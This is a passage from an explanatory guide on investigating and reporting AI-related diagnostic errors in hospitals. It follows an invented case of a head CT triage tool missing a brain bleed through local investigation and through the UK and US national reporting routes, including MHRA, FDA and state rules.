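| What staff saw | No flag on the reading list or the emergency department's screen |
| Queue | 01:10 scan ends; 01:13 it joins the list behind three others; 01:20 and 01:30 two flagged scans arrive and go ahead of it |
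| Delay | 01:50 to 02:20 radiologist on the telephone about an injured patient; 01:55 alarm for unread scans sounds and radiologist silences it |
| Discovery | 02:10 patient becomes drowsy; 02:33 radiologist opens the scan and sees bleeding; 02:35 radiologist telephones the emergency doctor |
| Immediate care | 02:45 doctor gives a drug to reverse the blood thinner; 04:00 patient moves to the neurosurgical ward for observation |
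| Physical harm | Moderate (provisional): drowsiness and a longer stay; effect of the delay unknown |
| Psychological harm | Not yet known; ward staff will ask the patient and family |
| Type of error | Wrong result accepted (provisional) |
| Other patients | None known; first missed bleed this week, so the tool stays in use |
| Evidence saved | Images sent to the tool, its result and score, system logs, copies of both screens, staff rota |
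| People informed | Clinical safety officer at 08:30, patient and daughter at 09:30, supplier at 11:00 |

The type applies even though the radiologist read the scan correctly, because the result of a tool that sets the reading order is accepted automatically, and in this case it stood until 02:33. The entry gives times and observations. It leaves out judgements such as "the radiologist should have answered the alarm" because the person writing it at the end of a night shift does not yet know why things happened.

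### Finding the cause

The investigation needs to be led by someone other than the radiologist on call or the named lead, who owns this hazard in the hazard log. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose tracing an incident through five stages: a weakness in the data or design, the AI's behaviour, how the output was used by people and in the workflow, the change in care, and the harm.

Examining the AI's output separately from the clinical notes matters because many errors in the output never reach the notes. In a study of 16 Kenyan clinics, reviewers found actively harmful AI recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. Looking only at the AI's output would overstate its effect, but the notes alone would not show the errors that clinicians had caught.

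For the invented bleed, the investigator tests four possible causes:

| Possible cause | Test | Invented finding |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Run the saved images through this version and the previous one | Both miss the bleed, which is thin and lies against the skull |
| User | Ask the radiologist and emergency doctor separately what they saw and expected | The emergency doctor assumed that the tool would have flagged any bleed, so did not telephone |
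| Workflow | Rebuild the queue from the logs | Two flagged scans went ahead, and the silenced alarm did not sound again |
| Staffing | Compare the rota and workload with other nights | One radiologist covered two hospitals, and nobody could take over the list during the call |

The update therefore did not cause the error, although the manufacturer still needs to be told about the weakness. For the finding about the emergency doctor, investigators also need to ask whether another competent doctor with the same screen and training would probably have done the same. In this example, the emergency doctor was temporary and had never learned that the tool misses some bleeds. The hazard log listed that training as a control, so the hospital had been relying on training that not all staff had received.

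The investigator can also use the logs to estimate what would have helped. At ten minutes per scan, the radiologist would have opened this one at 01:23, 70 minutes sooner, if the tool had flagged it. Answering the alarm at 01:55 would have saved 38 minutes. Without any tool, the radiologist would have reached the scan at 01:43, 50 minutes sooner, after the three ahead of it and before the telephone call.

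These savings overlap, so the investigator cannot add them up or convert them into shares of the blame, but they are more useful for choosing a remedy. The hospital could cheaply introduce an alarm that sounds again after five minutes and then calls a second person, without waiting for the manufacturer. The last figure does not prove that the department would be better off without the tool, because one of the two scans that went ahead also showed a bleed, and that patient got a faster reading.

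Only a local investigation is likely to reach this level of detail. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that reports to device regulators rarely separate the AI from the hardware, data transfer, workflow and users around it.

### Discussing the case with colleagues

After the incident is logged, the case can also go to the department's learning meeting. The Royal College of Radiologists favours peer learning, in which colleagues reflect on a case together, over peer review, which often involves scoring each other's work. In its draft, the college forbids error scores, which make radiologists less likely to admit that they trusted a wrong AI result. It also expects every reporter to submit at least one case a year. For AI cases, it adds questions about what the tool produced, what the radiologist did, and whether the output influenced the decision.

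The draft also includes a grid that sorts cases by whether the AI and the human were right. The hypothetical bleed would count as "AI incorrect, human correct", which sounds like a success even though the patient waited 83 minutes. The grid works for tools that mark findings, but it doesn't record delays, so a department with a triage tool should also classify a case like this as a workflow problem.

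Each use of AI would have its own lead, who would review the collected cases at least quarterly. This lead could report to the governance group, would report significant errors by people who overruled the AI, and might suggest suspending the tool. The college, however, wants learning meetings strictly separate from investigations, and radiologists may hesitate to speak freely in front of someone with those duties. It would be safer for the AI lead to work from incident entries and audits, and for the person who runs the learning meeting to keep its cases separate.

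Anonymity is also hard to preserve in a department of ten radiologists, where anyone can check the rota to see who was on call. The college allows organisers to adapt cases or blend several together, which helps protect the people involved. But a blended case is no use as evidence, so the incident entry has to be complete on its own.

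## Reporting to national bodies in the United Kingdom

Once staff have entered an AI-related diagnostic error in the hospital's own system, they may also have to tell NHS England, the MHRA and the Care Quality Commission (CQC), and the patient may have a legal right to an explanation. In England, the four routes work like this:

| Route | Who acts | What triggers it | Compulsory? | What happens next |
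|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE) | Staff, through the hospital's incident system | Something unexpected that harmed a patient or could have done | Voluntary, unless the record fulfils another legal duty | NHS England looks for new or neglected risks but does not investigate single events |
| Yellow Card | Staff, patients or relatives | A suspected problem with a medical device | No, but manufacturers have their own duty to report | The MHRA tells the manufacturer, looks for similar cases and may investigate |
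| CQC notification | The hospital | Certain deaths, serious injuries and other events | Yes | The CQC may ask questions, inspect or take enforcement action |
| Duty of candour | The hospital | An incident that appears to have caused moderate harm or worse, or could do so | Yes | The patient receives an account, an apology and the results of any enquiries |

### What reaches the national database

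LFPSE replaced an older national system that closed in June 2024. Hospital staff rarely use it directly. In *Record a patient safety event*, NHS England asks them to record incidents in the hospital's own system, which shares them with LFPSE. Every later amendment also goes to the national database, according to NHS England's *Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE) Service*, so staff don't have to wait for an investigation to finish before reporting. Reporting individual incidents is mostly voluntary, but the NHS Standard Contract requires hospitals to be able to do it.

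NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* requires staff to grade the harm that occurred, not the harm that might have occurred. If an AI tool misses a large bleed but a radiologist happens to open the scan a minute later, this near miss counts as an incident but is graded "no harm", the same as a trivial slip. Anyone who sorts the national records by harm will pass over it. When no patient was involved, for example if staff testing an update find that it has stopped the tool from flagging scans, they instead state whether the fault creates a risk of severe harm or death within two weeks. NHS England uses the answer to decide what to review first.

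AI faults can affect many patients at once, but the national form has room for the details of at most ten. For a larger group, staff need only enter the patient with the most serious harm and describe the rest in free text. A faulty update that delayed 50 readings could therefore appear as a single case in a simple count.

The first organisation to discover an error should record it, even if the error happened elsewhere. If a neurosurgical centre finds a bleed that another hospital's tool and radiologist both missed, the centre makes the record and the other hospital becomes responsible for it. This is useful in radiology, where a scan may pass through two hospitals and an outside reporting firm.

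NHS England's guidance does not mention a field for AI involvement, and the national form does not appear to have one. A hospital can add an AI checkbox to its own form, but only fields on the national list go to the Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE) service, so the answer would stay in the hospital unless staff also put it in the free-text description. NHS England plans to use machine learning to find common factors across events, but this cannot identify an AI product if staff did not name it in the report.

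NHS trusts also submit most of their CQC notifications through LFPSE. NHS England routinely shares the data with the CQC so that trusts do not have to report the same event twice. Independent hospitals generally have to notify the CQC directly.

### Yellow Card and the manufacturer's deadlines

The Yellow Card scheme began in 1964 for doctors to report side effects of medicines, and it now also covers medical devices, including AI. NHS England shares LFPSE reports with the MHRA, but they are a poor substitute for a Yellow Card because they describe what went wrong with a patient's care and may not identify the software precisely enough for the MHRA to trace it.

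Manufacturers must report serious incidents to the MHRA under post-market surveillance regulations that took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. They must also have a surveillance plan, collect information for as long as the device is in use and review it at set intervals. An incident can be a malfunction, a fall in performance, a user error caused by the device's design, or inadequate instructions. It is serious if it directly or indirectly led, or might have led, to a death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. Including indirect harm is essential for software that analyses scans, because it can harm patients only through what people do, or fail to do, with its results.

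A manufacturer has two days to tell the MHRA about a serious threat to public health, ten for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration, and 15 for any other serious incident. It then has to investigate and send the MHRA its conclusions. If it decides to correct the product, it also has to warn its customers in a field safety notice.

The manufacturer's reporting period starts on the day it becomes aware of the incident, so a telephone call from the hospital or a Yellow Card passed on by the MHRA can start it. If the hospital tells neither the manufacturer nor the MHRA, the manufacturer has nothing to report. Telling only the manufacturer is also risky, because the manufacturer then decides whether the MHRA hears about the case.

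### Choosing what to investigate

The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which NHS England introduced in 2022, governs how trusts respond to incidents. The previous framework required a full investigation of every incident that met the definition of "serious", and trusts produced many reports that led to little improvement. The new framework removes that threshold, and each trust instead studies its own incidents, complaints and risks. It then publishes a plan setting out which kinds of event it will investigate and which will get a quicker response, such as a structured discussion among the staff involved.

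Investigation is still compulsory for some incidents, including "never events" (a national list of preventable errors, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body) and deaths that were more likely than not due to problems in care. A bleed that an AI tool failed to flag is not on the list, so if the patient survives, the trust decides whether to investigate.

A trust that bases its plan on past incidents will find few that mention AI, because staff seldom recognise or name it, and may conclude that AI is a low priority. It would then investigate few AI cases and learn little about them. The framework allows a trust to investigate an event outside its plan if there is a lot to learn from it. A trust could sensibly investigate the first harmful error of each kind with each tool, then use a shorter review for repeats.

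### What the hospital must tell the patient

The statutory duty of candour applies to every provider registered with the CQC. For an NHS trust, it begins when, in a health professional's reasonable opinion, an unintended or unexpected incident in a patient's care appears to have caused, or could still cause, death, severe or moderate harm, or prolonged psychological harm. Nobody has to be at fault, and the hospital does not need to have established that the AI was the cause.

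As soon as reasonably practicable, someone from the hospital must tell the patient in person, give a true account of all the facts known so far, explain what enquiries will follow and apologise. The hospital must then put this in writing, with the results of any enquiries to date. Failing to notify the patient properly is a criminal offence. The regulation does not mention AI, but an account that left out a tool's known part in the delay would probably be incomplete. The apology is not in itself an admission of liability. The trust reports possible claims separately to NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England.

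The thresholds for recording harm and for candour differ. In LFPSE, distress that affects someone's normal activities for more than a few days can count as moderate psychological harm. The statutory duty of candour covers psychological harm only if it lasts, or is likely to last, at least 28 days. A patient distressed for two weeks by an AI scribe's false diagnosis could therefore be recorded nationally as moderately harmed but have no statutory right to an explanation on that ground. Doctors and nurses still have a professional duty to be open with patients, so the hospital should explain the error to this patient.

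### The missed bleed on every route

The hypothetical patient, aged 71, waited 83 minutes because the head CT tool did not flag the scan. If the hospital is an English NHS trust, the routes apply as follows:

| Route | Does the case qualify? | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| LFPSE | Yes | The hospital's system sends the radiologist's entry on Tuesday morning, and the named lead adds "AI" and "version 3.2" to the description |
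| CQC | Perhaps, if the delay caused a serious injury | The trust does nothing extra, because NHS England shares the record |
| Yellow Card | Yes | The named lead reports the product, version and missed bleed on Tuesday afternoon |
| Manufacturer's report to the MHRA | Open to dispute | The supplier learns of the case at 11:00 on Tuesday and has until the Wednesday 15 days later, or the Friday of the following week if the ten-day limit applies |
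| Incident response framework | The trust decides | The trust investigates, because this is the tool's first harmful miss |
| Duty of candour | Yes, since the harm appears moderate | A doctor speaks to the patient and her daughter at 09:30, and a letter follows |

"Moderate" is a reasonable harm grade if the patient needs less than two extra weeks in hospital and has no lasting damage. As far as anyone knows on Tuesday, the delay caused only her drowsiness and longer stay. NHS England classes an incident as severe if the patient needed immediate life-saving treatment. This patient did receive a drug to reverse her blood thinner, but she needed it because of bleeding caused by her fall, not because of the delay. If a specialist later concludes that the delay caused permanent harm, the hospital must raise the grade and explain the change in the record.

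The manufacturer's duty to report is less clear. The manufacturer could argue that nothing malfunctioned, because the tool's instructions state that it misses some bleeds. By that argument, no single miss would ever be reportable, however badly the patient fared. The hospital can reply that the instructions do not describe the tool's particular weakness with thin bleeds against the skull, and that inadequate instructions also count as an incident. The hospital's argument seems stronger here because the investigation found that the previous version of the tool missed the same bleed.

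A manufacturer must also watch for increases in less serious incidents, but it can see a pattern only if hospitals report enough of them. Suppose 20 hospitals use the invented tool and each has 25 missed bleeds a year. If they report one miss in 20, the manufacturer learns of 25 cases out of 500. If 100 of the 500 were thin bleeds against the skull, it would expect to hear of only five, from up to five hospitals.

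In a related point to the MHRA, ABHI, the trade association for British health technology companies, argued that enforcement focuses on tangible failures, whereas information systems do harm indirectly through misleading outputs, excessive trust, bias or drift. It said that detecting this harm requires monitoring performance as well as looking for "smoking gun" events. Its members would have to provide much of that monitoring, so it was not simply arguing for lighter rules. But routine monitoring would not reveal that the emergency doctor expected the tool to flag every bleed, so someone still has to report what happened.

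### Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland

LFPSE, the incident response framework and the CQC cover England only. The MHRA regulates devices across the UK, but NHS staff in Scotland and Northern Ireland report device problems through national centres instead of sending a Yellow Card themselves.

| | Serious incidents in care | Device problems found by NHS staff | Statutory duty of candour |
|---|---|---|---|
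| Scotland | Health boards review them under a national framework from Healthcare Improvement Scotland | Incident Reporting and Investigation Centre | Since April 2018, with a published annual report |
| Wales | Health boards report certain incidents to a national NHS Wales body | Yellow Card | Since April 2023, for harm that is more than minimal |
| Northern Ireland | Health trusts report serious adverse incidents to the Department of Health's planning group | Northern Ireland Adverse Incident Centre | None appears to be in force; professional duties still apply |

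Official guidance interprets the Welsh threshold of "more than minimal" harm as moderate harm or worse, although the wording suggests a lower threshold than England's. In Scotland, a health professional who was not involved in the incident must judge whether it meets the threshold. This is a useful safeguard when the person who accepted a wrong AI result might otherwise assess its effects. EU device law applies in Northern Ireland, so manufacturers follow EU reporting rules there instead of Great Britain's.

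These arrangements split the evidence about a product that all four nations use. A weakness in the head CT tool could appear once in each country's incident system without anyone seeing the four cases together. Someone is most likely to connect the cases through the device reports, since they all concern the same product and the MHRA works with both national centres.

### Scribes outside device law

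The MHRA's 2026 guidance leaves some ambient scribes outside device law, such as those that only transcribe or summarise, so the reporting routes that lead to the MHRA do not apply to errors involving them. HTN quotes the MHRA's advice that users of these products "should carefully consider what information and practices are needed to ensure safe deployment". This leaves hospitals to work out for themselves much of what device law would otherwise require of the manufacturer.

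The other routes remain open whatever the software's legal status, because they depend on what happened to the patient. For the patient whose scribe dropped "null" from "null demyelination", staff could record an incident in LFPSE, and the duty of candour would apply if the harm were serious or lasting enough. But the supplier would have no duty under device law to report the error to the MHRA or to warn other customers with a field safety notice. Under DCB0129, suppliers should still deal with safety problems after launch, but the standard gives the MHRA no role.

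A contract can close part of the gap by requiring the supplier to disclose serious errors found at other sites, but this protects only hospitals whose contracts include that requirement. It also produces no public record, so a trust choosing between two AI scribes cannot compare their error histories.

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) is investigating hospital scribes, which may supply some of the missing knowledge. In HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), its interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, described scribes as a technology that is spreading faster than understanding of its safety. HSSIB investigates to learn and does not assign blame or liability, so staff may tell it things they would not put in an incident form. It studies a small number of cases in depth, so it can explain how an omission gets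 past a clinician, but it can't measure how often this happens or quickly warn hospitals of a bad update.

The rules on which AI products count as medical devices may change. The National Commission's first recommendation concerns how to identify and classify these products, and the MHRA will begin consulting on it in 2027, according to the agency's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). A broader definition would bring more scribes under Yellow Card and the surveillance rules. It would also impose the costs of device regulation on simple transcription software, so a reporting duty for all clinical AI, whether or not it is a device, might be more proportionate.

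### What the National Commission heard and recommended

The National Commission's call for evidence ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and received 761 responses. From these, the MHRA (2026) found that some health professionals had limited awareness that Yellow Card already covers medical devices, including AI. Health professionals also said that safety incidents of all kinds go unreported, partly because of workload. Hospitals and other providers said it was difficult to report consistently across settings, and companies wanted clearer guidance on incident reporting for AI.

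The finding about Yellow Card came from written comments, so it does not show what percentage of professionals were unaware that the scheme applies. The respondents had chosen to take part and probably knew more about AI regulation than most hospital staff, so awareness on the wards is unlikely to be better.

According to the MHRA, between 61% and 68% of respondents in each main group disagreed that the current framework for post-market surveillance is sufficient. Industry respondents were the most likely to consider it sufficient, but only 23% did. The new surveillance rules had been in force for about six months when the call for evidence opened, so these answers may partly reflect experience of the old rules.

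Several respondents proposed a national reporting system for AI incidents, with guidance on what to report and what to leave out. One health professional wanted a central system that "mirrors" Yellow Card to collect errors, misdiagnoses and "hallucinations" (statements that a language model has made up). For AI devices, this would largely duplicate the existing scheme, and a fifth route could reduce reporting if tired staff had to choose between more forms. The idea has more merit for scribes and other software outside device law. However, adding an AI field to LFPSE would serve much of the same purpose at less cost, because staff already use the system and it covers products whether or not they are devices.

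The commission published its conclusions in September as the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). In the foreword, its chair and deputy chair write that people want reassurance that "concerns are heard and acted upon". According to HTN, the commission recommends improvements to Yellow Card and the sharing of safety information, more regular reports on how AI devices perform, and a defined process for manufacturers to report declining performance and emerging risks. It also wants fines for manufacturers that break the rules, and better communication of safety concerns to patients and professionals.

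Requiring manufacturers to report declining performance would address the weakness that the missed bleed exposed, because they could no longer wait for one miss to qualify as a serious incident. The reports would still depend on hospitals measuring misses, which few appear to do. Fines might make manufacturers report sooner, but could also make some reluctant to look for problems they would have to disclose.

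When the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, the MHRA promised draft guidance by December on how manufacturers should manage changes to AI devices. It also opened the third phase of AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators test new approaches on real products. This phase covers surveillance of devices already in use, and its findings will inform future guidance. A full timetable for the recommendations is due by spring 2027.

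The MHRA describes the reforms in an explainer as a way to make it easier for health professionals to give feedback and report problems. A hospital can already do some of this by adding a Yellow Card link to its own incident form, so that the link appears when someone ticks "yes" or "unsure" for AI.

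## Reporting to national bodies in the United States

American hospitals must by law report some harmful AI errors to the FDA or the manufacturer, whereas hospital staff in Britain can choose whether to tell the device regulator. The American duty covers only deaths and serious injuries, and only if the software is a medical device. Some states impose further duties, and hospitals can report other cases voluntarily. The United States has no close counterpart to LFPSE, the database that receives English hospitals' incident records.

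### What hospitals must report under the FDA's rule

The FDA's device reporting rule applies to hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient centres, but not to physicians' offices. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives these deadlines:

| Event | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in which a device may have played a part | Hospital | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
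| Serious injury in which a device may have played a part | Hospital | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Summary of the year's reports | Hospital | FDA | 1 January |
| Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | Manufacturer | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | Manufacturer | FDA | 5 working days |

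A hospital must report once it has information "from any source" that reasonably suggests the device may have contributed to the harm, according to the text of the rule on FindLaw. It does not have to prove that the device caused the harm. An injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage or impairment, or needs treatment to prevent such damage or impairment. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that user error can also make an event reportable. A case can therefore still be reportable if a radiologist trusted a wrong AI result.

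Under *21 CFR Part 803* (2024), the ten-day reporting period begins when medical personnel employed by or formally affiliated with the hospital learn of the event. If a radiologist discovers it, the period starts then, even if the hospital's safety office doesn't learn of the event for another week. The same probably applies to a radiologist at an outside firm that reads the hospital's scans under contract.

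Hospitals do not have to report a malfunction that harms nobody, such as the head CT tool ceasing to flag scans after an update, even if a recurrence could kill a patient. Manufacturers must report dangerous malfunctions that they learn about from any source, under the rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A telephone call from a hospital to the manufacturer can therefore lead to a compulsory report.

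### State laws

About half the states require hospitals to report certain adverse events to a state agency. Whether an event must be reported depends mostly on what happened to the patient, so these laws can cover events involving software that is not a medical device.

Pennsylvania's law is among the broadest, because it requires hospitals to report events that could have injured a patient as well as those that did. If a patient suffers an unanticipated injury that requires further care, the hospital must tell the state within 24 hours of confirming the event and inform the patient in writing within seven days. California lists the specific events that hospitals must report, most of them within five days. One is a death or serious disability associated with a device that functions "other than as intended". A hospital could argue that an AI tool with a known error rate was working as intended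 when it missed a bleed.

### Channels that hospitals may use

Staff can report device problems to the FDA through MedWatch, its voluntary reporting programme. MedWatch is the obvious route for malfunctions and near misses that the compulsory rule does not cover.

A hospital can also send reports to a patient safety organisation (PSO), a federally listed body that collects and analyses safety information from many hospitals. Under a 2005 federal law, material a hospital prepares for a PSO is confidential and privileged, so a patient's lawyer generally cannot obtain it or use it in court. The protection does not cover the medical record or other original documents. In the head CT example, the patient's lawyer could still obtain the scan, the AI result and the reading list logs, but the hospital's analysis of why the doctor did not telephone could be privileged. Reporting to a PSO does not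 satisfy the FDA's rule.

The Joint Commission has a separate process for sentinel events, which are safety events that cause a patient's death, permanent harm or severe harm. An accredited hospital must analyse the causes of such an event, normally within 45 working days, but can choose whether to report it to the commission.

ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, runs the newest channel. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ECRI extended its confidential Problem Reporting Network in August to errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. The network accepts reports about AI scribes and chatbots as well as medical devices, so it covers much of what the FDA does not. However, a voluntary network will not receive reports of errors that nobody recognises, and many of the safety leaders in ECRI's survey were unsure whether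 they had seen any. Confidential handling is also weaker than the legal privilege for PSO material, so a hospital worried about a lawsuit should ask ECRI which protection applies before it reports.

### The case for voluntary, blinded reports

The 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI recommends that hospitals treat an AI-related near miss or injury like any other safety event, record it internally, and share the details with an independent organisation that conceals the hospital's identity. Its examples of such events include unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and a major fall in performance after an update. It advises hospitals to report through a PSO or another existing route where possible, and through the FDA's routes if the AI is a regulated device. It also advises them to name someone with responsibility for AI safety events.

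The guidance gives two main reasons for this choice. Pooled reports would let hospitals find patterns and learn from each other without exposing patients or institutions. Voluntary reporting would also reduce the risk of a "stifling regulatory burden" that might limit innovation. The first reason is persuasive, since a hospital that fears publicity or a lawsuit may report nothing. The second is a preference about regulation, and the guidance cites no evidence that voluntary reporting uncovers more AI errors than a legal duty would.

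Blinding can also make an error harder to investigate. A report that conceals the hospital can still name the product and version, but an investigator may also need to know which scanner produced the images and how the hospital had set the tool's threshold. The receiving organisation should therefore know who sent the report, so that it can ask questions, and remove the hospital's name only when it shares the findings, though the guidance does not settle this.

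The coalition was also preparing a Health AI Registry as an example of voluntary reporting. It is unclear how far the registry or the planned certification programme has progressed, so hospitals cannot yet rely on either for reporting.

### The missed bleed in an American hospital

Suppose that the invented hospital is in Pennsylvania, and that the same patient becomes drowsy during her 83-minute wait.

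The FDA's rule applies if the tool may have contributed to a serious injury. A cautious hospital would report this case, because bleeding in the head threatens life, the patient got worse during the delay, and she needed a drug to limit the bleeding. The hospital could still argue that the bleeding came from her fall and that she has no lasting damage. The radiologist learned of the miss early on Tuesday, so the hospital has until the Tuesday two weeks later to send the manufacturer the official form. The call to the supplier at 11:00 on the first day does not replace the form, but it starts the manufacturer's own 30-day deadline.

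As in Britain, the manufacturer might point to the tool's stated limits, which resemble those of real products. The clearance summary for CuraRad-ICH, a product that also flags suspected bleeds for earlier reading, states that it is not intended to rule out haemorrhage, according to Innolitics. The FDA has also warned that software for detecting blocked brain arteries can miss cases and that radiologists should still read unflagged scans, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA says AI doesn't exclude LVO cases from radiologist review*. These limits might excuse a manufacturer from reporting a harmless miss as a malfunction. They matter less when a patient is seriously injured, because the only test is then whether the device may have contributed.

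Pennsylvania's law is easier to apply. The patient needed a longer stay because of an unanticipated injury, so the hospital must tell the state within 24 hours of confirming this and write to her within seven days. The case is a sentinel event only if the harm proves severe or permanent. The hospital can also send its analysis to a PSO and report the tool's weakness with thin bleeds to ECRI. If the radiologist had happened to open the scan after ten minutes and the patient had come to no harm, only the state would have required a report.

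### AI outside the device rule

The FDA's rule does not apply to decision support software that meets the four legal criteria for not counting as a device. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on these criteria. It no longer intends to enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program that suggests a drug from the patient's record and shows its reasons may not be a device, and an AI scribe that only drafts notes usually isn't.

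If an AI scribe drops the word "null" from a test result and a patient receives unnecessary treatment, neither the hospital nor the supplier has to report the error to the FDA. State law may still require the hospital to report it, and the hospital can also report it to a patient safety organization (PSO) or ECRI.

It is uncertain whether many newer products count as medical devices. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other content. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the paper does not explain which uses of generative AI are devices. A hospital should ask the supplier for the product's status in writing before using it, because staff who discover an error at night cannot be expected to work out the legal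 position.

### What the FDA's database shows

Reports under the rule go into a public database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues linked it to 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. They classed 91% as malfunctions, 9% as injuries and 0.2%, or two reports, as deaths. According to the report narratives, neither death was related to the device.

A blood glucose monitor and a laboratory system that identifies microbes accounted for 594 of the 943 reports. The high count does not show that these products were unusually dangerous, because their manufacturers may have been more diligent about reporting. The database also does not record how often hospitals and patients used each device, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

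Only two of the reports concerned products with the code QAS. The FDA uses this code for software that prioritises scans or alerts clinicians to urgent findings, according to the *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*. The head CT tool would belong to this category, which dates from 2018. On the original estimate, the invented hospital's tool alone would miss about 50 bleeds a year. Most misses do no serious harm and hospitals need not report them, so the two reports provide almost no evidence of how often such tools fail.

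The share of reports that concern the AI itself is also uncertain. A Reuters investigation, republished in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Some of the 115 may involve ordinary software faults, and some of the others may involve AI errors that the person reporting did not recognise. Many devices on the list are also mainly hardware, so a report about one may concern a broken part. According to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, nearly a quarter of the entries are imaging systems such as scanners, where AI typically sharpens images or helps position the patient.

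Wrong AI outputs are hard to find in MAUDE partly because the form sorts events into death, injury and malfunction. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that estimates an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. One such case doesn't show that the software is faulty, since about a fifth of patients given that estimate should be healthy. If only 30 of 100 patients given that estimate had the disease, the software would clearly be faulty, but nobody reviewing the patients one at a time would see this. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless without anyone filing a report.

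None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general. Without a location, an analyst cannot tell whether a tool is failing at one hospital or at many.

It can also be hard to decide what counts as an AI error. In one case, analysis of a heart scan gave a negative result, but the patient later had severe chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. The manufacturer, HeartFlow, reported an injury and then concluded that a human analyst had made the mistake. Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong category because the software was not at fault. However, the FDA's rule covers user error, and a false result from a service that combines software and people is worth knowing about, whoever caused it. A separate field for the cause would be more useful than leaving the case out.

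Problems can lead to a recall without first appearing in MAUDE. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices up to August 2024 and found MAUDE reports for only 52. Of the 43 recalled devices, 29 had no reports. The study matched records by product and company names, so it may have missed some reports, and manufacturers can discover faults through their own tests. Even so, a hospital that finds no MAUDE reports for a product has learned very little about its safety.

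### The injuries that Reuters investigated

The most serious cases in the Reuters investigation involve TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the roughly three years before its manufacturer added AI in 2021, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly after the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Two patients had strokes and have sued.

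Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury. Integra is right that the reports cannot establish a cause. The increase is also hard to interpret without knowing how many operations used TruDi before and after the change. But the reports do not show that the AI was safe either, and they justify an investigation.

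The other manufacturers also disputed what the reports meant. One report alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyses ultrasound images in pregnancy, attached the wrong labels to parts of the fetus. Its owner, Samsung Medison, said the report did not indicate a safety issue. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event, that some of the other cases involved the display of data, and that no patient was harmed. It declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case. Outsiders cannot check such conclusions from the database.

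### The dispute over compulsory reporting

Device makers oppose broad new monitoring duties. When the FDA asked in 2025 how to measure how well AI devices perform in use, the trade group AdvaMed argued that existing quality rules already cover this and that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation, according to MedTech Dive. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that AI models that do not change by themselves may need no special monitoring. In November 2026, AdvaMed was still urging the FDA to avoid monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026).

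The objection that reporting is burdensome is strongest for routine errors. If 100 hospitals like the hypothetical one had to report every missed bleed and false flag, the FDA would receive more than 100,000 reports a year about one product, most about patients who were not harmed. The argument about unchanging models is weaker, as the British breast screening service found when it upgraded its mammography system.

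Hospitals want more monitoring, but they want manufacturers to do it. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that rural hospitals in particular may lack the staff to do the monitoring. It also wants the agency to add AI-specific risks to the reporting categories, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups again asked the FDA in October 2026 to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. Manufacturers know their software best, but hospitals cannot leave all the monitoring to them, because manufacturers rarely learn the patient's final diagnosis unless the hospital supplies it.

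Andrea Downing, president of the patient rights group the Light Collective, told the FDA that people experience AI errors as extra visits, extra tests and distress. The current reporting rule captures little of this because it covers only serious harm.

A legal duty to report would not be enough by itself. Despite Pennsylvania's broad reporting law, Taylor found very few reports there that described AI as a cause. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers also report quarterly on a device's performance and on changes to its data and conditions of use. Requiring these summary reports, with individual reports only for serious events and new types of failure, seems more useful than requiring a report of every wrong output.

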